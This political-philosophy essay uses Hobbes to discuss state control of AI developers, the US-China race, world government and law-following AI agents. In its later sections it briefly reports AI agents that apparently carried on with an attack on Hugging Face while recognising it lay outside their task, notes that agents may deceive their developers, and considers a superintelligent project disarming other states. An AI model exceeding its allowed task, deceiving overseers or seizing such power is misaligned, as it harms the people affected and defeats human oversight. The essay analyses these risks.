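Hobbes's best evidence for the state of nature was the behaviour of kings. In chapter 13 he describes them watching one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. Nobody rules over them, which is also why Thompson called international law fake. By Hobbes's definition, this means they are always at war. But Hobbes adds that their hostility does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so a farmer behind a guarded frontier can still plant and harvest.

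Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, gives two further reasons why states can bear anarchy better than people can. A person has to sleep and can die from a single blow, but a state can post guards in shifts and may recover even from defeat. States are also very unequal. Hobbes thought life without government unbearable because the weakest man could kill the strongest, but a weak state such as Belgium has never been able to destroy a strong one such as Germany.

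Hobbes gives rulers wide freedom to act on their fears. He says in chapter 30 that a sovereign has the same right to secure his people as any man has to secure his own body, and in chapter 17 that kingdoms act justly when they subdue or weaken their neighbours because they have no other way to be secure. But he does not recommend conquest, and he compares war for profit to gambling, which leaves most players poorer. Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), notes that *De Cive* lists spying first among the needs of defence, followed by fortifications, arms and money. A government that followed this advice and feared a rival's AI would begin by finding out what the rival had.

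### The race argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. By about 2027, AI may do the work of AI researchers, and it could then improve itself into superintelligence within a year or so.
2. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
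3. China could catch up by stealing models and methods from badly guarded American companies, or by building more data centres and power stations.
4. No start-up can keep out a hostile state's spies, or should command such a weapon.
5. So the government will have to take charge.

Aschenbrenner did not think this required formal nationalisation. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which is closer to subordination than to absorption.

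No such project existed in December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed. He was right that intelligence agencies would want the models. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review in June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. But Aschenbrenner expected the government and the companies to work more closely together, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to exclude one of its best suppliers.

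The argument depends mostly on step 2, which in turn depends on how much a lead is worth. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this with the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026. If a new material takes 24 months to reach production, a country gains little by discovering it a few months early. But if AI also speeds up manufacturing and testing, the leader can use each result to reach the next one sooner, and the gap may keep widening. The value of a few months' lead therefore depends on how quickly factories and laboratories change.

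Step 5 doesn't follow from the first four, because a state that fears theft can order companies to protect their models better, and help pay for the added security, without running the companies.

### Washington and Beijing

Triolo argues that Beijing has less need to nationalise its AI developers, which many Americans assume it could simply do, because it already has many ways to direct them. It makes developers register their models, reviews their security, influences who gets computing power, and guides firms through the Communist Party and partnerships with state-owned companies. Nationalisation could also weaken the best Chinese laboratories, which need talented engineers, open research and paying customers, and might lose all three if they answered mainly to officials. Triolo expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in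 a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. Even then, he expects it to try tighter licensing and direct instructions before seizure.

He expects Washington to tighten its control gradually, as the forecasts of soft nationalisation do, and to consider seizure only after a crisis or if milder controls fail. Six months later, Washington had not got far. Review before release was still voluntary, and Anthropic was still contesting its designation, whereas a Chinese developer would be unlikely to sue the army over a contract.

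American AI developers seem to work more closely with their country's armed forces than Chinese developers do with China's. Triolo found no evidence that China's AI laboratories were deeply involved in its military industry. A government with more control over its developers does not necessarily make more military use of them, so control is not a reliable measure of strength in the race between states.

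Each side also sees the other's controls as preparation for conflict. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a private company's scruples limit it, while American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Hobbes called this kind of distrust diffidence, and it can lead two governments to war even when both would prefer peace. Controls may also weaken the country that imposes them. Triolo thinks the restriction on Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to choose downloadable Chinese models, because Washington cannot take those away.

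Leaders' fear of a rival may change a state even if the fear is unfounded. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that preparing for war forced European rulers to build strong states. Comparing the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, Wang finds that where leaders saw sharper competition over AI, governments did more to strengthen their powers, including those to raise resources, direct industry and gather information. But Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened such powers, so the comparison cannot show what they would have done without the rivalry.

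### One project or several?

A government that absorbed several AI companies would have to decide whether to merge them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined that choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note.

A merger would end the commercial race among Western developers, which tempts them to neglect safety. It would also end useful competition, in which companies look for faults in one another's systems and try to appear more responsible. Regulation might curb the race while preserving that competition.

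The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the computing power could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead leaves more time to slow down when the models become dangerous. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a merger saves it six months, so its lead grows to 18. If China responds by merging its own developers and saves nine months, the American lead falls to nine months, shorter than before either country merged its developers. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would struggle to defend a pause, however long its lead.

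A single project would have fewer systems to guard, and the government could give it the best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

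Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals who might expose secret loyalties, and it would probably give the public less access to the best AI. A president could also supervise one project much more closely than five. Legislators could require outside checks, but a later government can repeal a rule more easily than it can remove several strong competitors. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain this is.

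Hobbes would not have shared their main worry, the concentration of power, because he thought power should be concentrated. He would have cared most about defence, but they find no clear advantage for a single project there. The rivalry with China therefore gives little support for a merger, even if one ignores the danger to liberty.

### An appetite for dominion

Absorbing AI firms into the state could speed up the race that supporters of absorption want to win. If Beijing saw an American takeover of these firms as preparation for an attack, it would have the same reason as Hobbes's farmer to act first.

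Hobbes saw the danger of wanting too much power over other countries. In chapter 29 he lists "the insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases of a state. He says it brings wounds from the enemy and conquests that never unite with the rest of the state and are often "with less danger lost than kept". He thus allows a ruler to expand out of fear but not out of appetite. But a neighbour cannot see which motive a ruler has, and the ruler may not know either. President Trump framed his June order on AI partly in terms of "global AI dominance", which Chinese officials could reasonably attribute to either fear or appetite.

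A large enough lead in AI might end the rivalry. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence. The project that owned it might raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up, so its governing board would in effect rule the world. Other states might prevent this by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips until they received a copy of the model. This is speculative, because nobody knows how fast such progress would be or whether one project could keep it to itself.

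A private company is the developer least likely to reach that position, because its government starts with far more force and can step in. Only another state could do the same to a government project. Absorbing the company would therefore remove a check that matters to the whole world, even if it made the government safer from the company.

The Forethought note still favours a government project over a private one, because company boards were not designed to hold political power and a chief executive might ignore them. It recommends a coalition of democracies, so that the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Hobbes could accept such a coalition as a sovereign assembly if it settled every question by a binding vote, but not if each member kept a veto.

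### A sovereign of the world?

If people escape the state of nature by creating a sovereign, states would seem to need one too. Several writers drew this conclusion from the spread of nuclear weapons, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka named it the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Nuclear weapons weakened both of Bull's reasons for thinking states are safer than people in the state of nature, since they can destroy a country within hours and might let a small country destroy a large one. But Bull observed that the fear of destruction had left states in a standoff rather than driving them towards a world government.

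Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign. Bull suggests one reason Hobbes's argument for a sovereign may not extend that far: people form states partly to resist outsiders, and humanity as a whole has none. Hobbes could certainly have imagined a world sovereign, since Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed to rule the whole world. Grewal thinks he considered one unnecessary because he expected that a state orderly enough to keep peace at home would seldom start wars abroad.

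Scholars who think Hobbes believed war between states was permanent often quote a late dialogue in which a character says that nations will invade one another "upon every visible advantage". Grewal replies that the character is a lawyer whose views Hobbes was attacking. His warning about the quotation is fair, but it does not make the hope of peace any more realistic. Most of the governments that went to war in 1914 kept good order at home, and that did not prevent the war.

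Nuclear weapons made strong states vulnerable to weaker ones, which brought them closer to the equality of Hobbes's state of nature. A decisive lead in AI would do the reverse, because every other country would be vulnerable to the one with superintelligence. Countries have a reason to make a covenant when they can endanger each other as equals, but a country that cannot resist can only submit. Bull finds nothing in Hobbes to justify resisting "some new Alexander" about to conquer the world once people's own governments can no longer protect them. Hobbes's logic therefore leads to a world sovereign more easily through conquest than through agreement.

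It also gives people little reason to care whether the conqueror is American or Chinese, which usually matters a great deal to supporters of the race argument. In the same late dialogue, the lawyer asks why people would be worse off under a foreign conqueror than under their own absolute king. The philosopher reminds him how the Normans humiliated the English. Bull thinks this is a good answer, but not one that Hobbes could have drawn from *Leviathan*.

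### Countries with nothing to absorb

Most governments have no frontier developer to absorb. Leicht expects that, by default, their countries will bear the risks of AI and receive few of the benefits. He thinks their best remedy is to become hard to replace. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are already good at some of the specialised manufacturing that an AI economy needs, and a US ally could also offer data centres in return for access to American models.

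A group of allied democracies could build a frontier model of their own. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so waiting two years would nearly double the cost. Together the allies could afford this, but they would also need about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. The US government could withhold both, impose tariffs, or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

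The Forethought note on world government recommends that the leading project share its benefits widely and give outsiders credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, frightened governments might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch an attack. But Hobbes thought promises were worthless without a power to enforce them, and nobody could enforce a promise by a state that could disarm everyone else. A country that makes an essential part has some power because it can stop deliveries, but only until the stronger country learns to make the part itself, which the United States would have strong reasons to do.

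A country can use foreign AI without losing its sovereignty, just as it could buy foreign rifles. Hobbes would ask whether its government could still protect people if the supplier refused to sell, and the restriction on Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to ask the same question. In 2026, a foreign government could at least bargain with several American companies. If Washington absorbed and merged them, that government would have to bargain with another sovereign.

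## Can a state be checked without dividing sovereignty?

A government could have final authority over every AI company and still be safe to live under, if something reliably held it to rules. Hobbes thought nothing could do this. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he calls the belief that a sovereign is subject to the civil laws a seditious doctrine. He accepts that God's laws bind every ruler, but argues that a ruler who makes the civil law can also repeal it. Such a ruler is subject only to himself, which Hobbes calls freedom, not subjection.

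### A judge above the judge

Hobbes's regress argument follows from this. A country that set its laws above the ruler would need a judge who could punish him. That judge would be a new sovereign and would need a judge too, "and so continually without end".

Suppose Congress forbade the president to use AI for mass surveillance, and created inspectors who could shut down any model used that way. If the inspectors have the final say on what counts as surveillance, they rule the president in that matter. If a court can overrule them, the court rules the president instead. If the president can ignore the court, the law does not constrain the president. Hobbes concludes that someone must have the final say and be bound by no law, and that a country that pretends otherwise may one day fight over who that is.

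Hobbes also thought that a single limit could be dangerous. The Athenians once made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the nearby island of Salamis. Solon got round the law by pretending to be mad and proposing it in verse. Otherwise, Hobbes says, Athens would have had an enemy permanently at its gates. A legislature that permanently banned its army from using autonomous weapons could similarly regret it. But the story is an argument against limits that nobody can lift, and most written constitutions can be amended.

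### Rules without a ruler

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the most influential reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His main target was John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who thought, like Hobbes, that law is the command of a sovereign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, Hobbes and Austin both thought the idea of a legally limited sovereign was self-contradictory.

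Hart imagined an absolute king, Rex, whose son succeeds him when he dies. The son's first order is law at once, although nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying him. Hart concluded that people must already accept a rule about who may make law. He called a legal system's basic test of valid law its rule of recognition. This rule exists because judges and officials apply it and criticise anyone who departs from it.

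If Hart is right, the regress stops at a shared practice, which can include limits. Officials who accept that whatever Rex commands is law could equally accept that his commands are law except about religion. A decree about religion would then be void, like a will that nobody witnessed, and no one would have to punish Rex for issuing it.

Bishop Hoadly told the English king in 1717 that whoever has the final authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. A queen who may not legislate on religion, but who has the final say on what that limit means, could close the shops on Sundays and call it a day of rest. Hart answered a similar worry with the example of a game in which the scorer's ruling is final. The scorer may make mistakes that nobody can correct, but he is still supposed to apply a scoring rule. The game becomes a different one, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", only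 if the players let him award points as he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that New Zealand's courts cannot strike down legislation, so Parliament has to police its own constitutional limits, and that parliaments of this kind typically do so responsibly.

An essay from King's College London gives the Hobbesian answer that rules "per se are powerless" without a human will behind them. That is true, but a king also depends on guards who accept his orders, and Hobbes admitted that power rests on opinion. A better defence of Hobbes is that his rule, to obey the king in everything, is simpler. Frightened people can follow it without agreeing about anything else, but if they allow exceptions, they may quarrel over what the exceptions cover. We would need historical evidence to know how often such quarrels destroy a state.

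### Governments that lasted

In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka pointed out that limited and divided governments have kept the peace for long periods, which should have been impossible if Hobbes was right. One explanation is that no one needs to have the final decision on everything. A constitution can give one body the final decision on taxes and another the final decision on criminal verdicts, so that neither stands above the other.

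Britain, for example, limited its monarchy in the settlement of 1689. It has since had Jacobite risings and lost most of Ireland after a guerrilla war, but its monarchs and parliaments have never fought each other again. The much less limited monarchies of France and Russia both ended in revolution.

A defender of Hobbes can reply that the record of divided government is worse than it looks. *Could a system of divided and limited government count as a Hobbesian sovereign?*, a 2008 post on the scholarly blog Hobbes today, points out that the United States collapsed into civil war before it was a hundred years old. The war supports Hobbes in that the Southern states and the federal government each claimed the right to judge whether a state could leave the Union, with no common judge whom both would obey. In 1857 the Supreme Court had tried to settle the dispute over slavery in the western territories,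 and made it worse. But Congress, the president and the courts did not go to war with one another, and the division of power among them has lasted for more than 160 years since.

Another defence is that these governments were never really limited. In the same discussion, the legal scholar Paul Gowder suggested that each branch of the American government is limited only by the others, so Hobbes could say the branches together have unlimited power. Susanne Sreedhar, who has written on Hobbes and resistance, asked which countries today would then not count as absolutist. Her question is hard to answer. If almost any working constitution qualifies as a Hobbesian sovereign, a Hobbesian has no objection in principle to courts that review how a president uses AI.

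### The right to struggle

Jean Hampton's objection in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) starts from Hobbes's own premise that every subject keeps the right to resist an attempt on his life. The subject himself has to decide when his life is in danger, because he might be dead before a court could rule. But a government can endanger him in many ways besides executing him, such as starting a hopeless war or letting the granaries run empty. If he may judge all of these dangers, he is always deciding whether the sovereign is still worth obeying.

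*Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993) describes this as a change from a slave-master relation to a principal-agent one. The ruler would then be more like a lawyer, whom the client can dismiss. By Hobbes's reasoning about judges, the subjects would be the final authority, and there would never have been an absolute sovereign.

In *Resisting the Scaffold*, Sheridan (2011) defends Hobbes by reading the right to resist narrowly. Subjects have authorised the sovereign to judge what the common peace and safety require, and the sovereign also decides which matters concern peace and safety. A condemned man may therefore resist the hangman, but he may not conclude that the government has become a danger to the public.

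Sheridan's distinction works well for the condemned person but less well for the executioner. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the words of a subject's submission do not by themselves bind him to kill anyone. He may refuse a dangerous or dishonourable task unless refusing "frustrates the end for which the sovereignty was ordained". That end is the people's safety, so a soldier who receives such an order has to consider whether their safety requires it. This is the kind of judgment Sheridan reserves for the sovereign. Hampton probably goes too far in treating the ruler as an employee, but Hobbes leaves the people who carry out orders more judgment than an absolute sovereign could comfortably allow.

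### Who is sovereign in the United States?

Morris's *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty* defines a sovereign as "the ultimate source of political power within a realm". Such a sovereign is hard to identify in the US federal government. The president commands the armed forces but depends on Congress for money, and the Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress can remove a president, who can veto its bills. The courts can strike down the acts of both, but they have no troops to enforce their rulings. In 1957, when a federal court ordered a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, to admit nine black students, they could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent paratroopers.

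*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a system like the American one may escape Hobbes's regress if definite rules govern it, but that the power to enforce has to follow the power to decide. Enforcement followed the court's decision at Little Rock because the president chose to support the court.

Austin's solution was that the people are sovereign. Hart objected that if law is what a sovereign commands its subjects to do, the people would be commanding themselves. The historian Richard Tuck finds a more promising version in Hobbes, in which the people sleep while officials govern and wake to vote on fundamental questions. *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity* (Field 2020) disputes this both as a reading of Hobbes and as an idea. Even if Tuck is right, the American people would find it hard to act as this kind of sovereign, because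 a constitutional amendment needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than two centuries after Congress proposed it. The fastest ratification took 100 days, in 1971. That might be quick enough to respond to a dangerous use of AI, but only if the country was already nearly unanimous.

All this weakens the demand that an AI company obey "the sovereign". Ben Thompson wanted Anthropic to leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, but these are separate authorities, and Congress had not made the decision the Pentagon wanted to enforce. In March 2026 a secretary's order and a judge's order contradicted each other. Hobbes says in chapter 26 that a law must carry "manifest signs" that it comes from the sovereign's will. So a company is not rebelling when it asks a court whether an official has the authority he claims. In the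 United States, a company's duty to obey the sovereign is in practice a duty to obey valid laws and court orders.

The duty gives no guidance if the branches of government openly disagree and no court has ruled. Suppose that, during a disputed election, the president orders a developer to cut off Congress's access to its models, and Congress orders it to keep access open. Whatever the company does will help one side, perhaps decisively. Hobbes would say that dividing power forces a subject to judge between its masters in this way. Congress could reduce the danger by settling beforehand whose order stands until a court decides.

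### Machines that refuse

Hart, Kavka and Hampton all rely on people who can refuse orders. A rule of recognition lasts only as long as officials act on it, and a court's ruling against a president has little effect if every soldier and clerk ignores it. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a son may refuse to execute his own father because others will do it if ordered. A ruler with obedient machines would always have a substitute for anyone who refused. Officials could then refuse many orders without frustrating the state, but their refusals would no longer prevent those orders from being carried out.

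*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that serve whoever employs them but refuse to break important laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their employer and they expect to get away with it. A henchman resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of the penalties. A law-following agent would treat the law as a reason to act, as Hart's officials do, whether or not the agent has anything like a belief.

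O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may get nothing, because there is no human warden to sue, the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune. They therefore think it much better to have an agent that would not have faked the note.

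Proponents of law-following AI would give AI agents legal duties but not rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls their central innovation. For sensitive government work, they would also require evidence that an agent follows the law before it is deployed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that an agent should obey the law even when instructed to break it.

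A law-following agent might have offered a compromise in the dispute over Claude. The Pentagon wanted a model for any lawful use, and such an agent would refuse only unlawful ones. But it would also do some of what Anthropic feared, such as piecing together legally bought records of Americans' movements. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that many immoral actions are legal, and allow that agents may need other constraints too. Human officials sometimes balk at cruel orders even when they are lawful. But if a despot controlled the legislature and had it legalise persecution, an agent constrained only by law would stop refusing to take part as soon as the law changed.

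Congress would also have to protect the agent's refusals, because the appeals court in Washington counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. The Pentagon would have similar grounds to doubt a model that might reject a general's order as illegal, unless the law required that ability.

### Who trains the refusal?

The legality of many orders is unclear, so an AI agent needs a way to judge them. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an action legal. But some rules that bind the president are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

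The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that reject the president's interpretation. If Congress could not, a president might avoid the safeguard by having a lawyer declare an order legal. If Congress could, the agents would enforce someone else's reading of the law against the head of the government they work for. Hobbes warned in chapter 26 that a clever interpreter can give a law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator".

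The courts could also become too powerful. If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could redirect all of them in an afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but the panel would still have more immediate power over the government than any court has had over human officials, who take time to persuade.

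Whoever trains the agents has a less visible kind of power, because training shapes what thousands of them will recognise as an illegal order. Suppose an illegal order must pass through ten officers, each with a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten let it through is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. Now replace the officers with ten copies of a model that stops 90 per cent of illegal orders. If the copies all judge alike, the order gets through 10 per cent of the time, even though the model is three times as likely to refuse as any one officer. Real officers influence one another, so they are a weaker check than in this calculation, but they have not all had the same training.

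A trainer becomes a second sovereign only if nobody can overrule it. A developer is closer to one of Hobbes's ministers if it trains agents to a standard that Congress has written, lets outsiders test them, and can lose the work to a competitor. If it chose its own standard in secret and its agents ran the army, it would hold something close to sovereignty, however public-spirited it was. So would a president who controlled the training. The agents' refusals can restrain a president only if someone else controls the training, because otherwise he could remove the refusals before giving the order.

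*Anthropic, State, and Utopia*, an episode of the podcast The Frontier with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, discussed whether Congress will eventually try to write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Elected legislators would then set the standard, but a bare majority could also rewrite the values of every government AI agent, which is a reason to require a supermajority. Hobbes would see another mixed monarchy if Congress wrote the standard, a company trained the agents, an outside body tested them and judges settled disputes. Kavka's evidence suggests that such arrangements can work, but all of it comes from governments made up of people.

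It is also uncertain whether anyone can reliably train AI agents to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail and that an agent may deceive its developers. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Until training is more reliable, a government that wants a check on illegal orders should keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as authorising arrests or releasing weapons.

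### Companies as a counterweight

Independent developers might also provide a check on the state. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu argued that a monarchy that abolished the privileges of its nobles, clergy and towns would soon become either a popular state or a despotism. He defended these bodies, some of which Hobbes had compared to worms, because they stood between the king and everyone else.

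AI companies are badly placed to restrain a government by refusing to serve it. A company's refusal cannot stop the state if the state can find a replacement, as the Pentagon did for Anthropic, and a Hobbesian would say the state has reason to take control of any company it cannot replace. If all the developers refused together, they could stop a tyrant, but they could also threaten to refuse over a new tax or safety law, and voters could not remove them.

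Separate AI companies are more useful as a source of different models. If two developers train their models separately, and each model misses 10 per cent of illegal orders, both will miss only 1 per cent of them if their mistakes are unrelated. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because developers use similar methods and data, but two models would still be safer than two copies of one. Courts, legislators and journalists could also use a competitor's model to examine what the president's agents had done, whereas if the state had merged the companies, they would have to ask the president for access to a model.

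AI companies can help check the state even if the government licenses all of them strictly, as long as it cannot withdraw a licence to punish a company for criticising it or for helping a court investigate it. Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation offers some protection against this, but companies that depend on government contracts may keep quiet anyway. A state that fears depending on one developer has its own reason to keep several in business. Its critics would want that too, along with access for the courts and the press to models as good as the government's.
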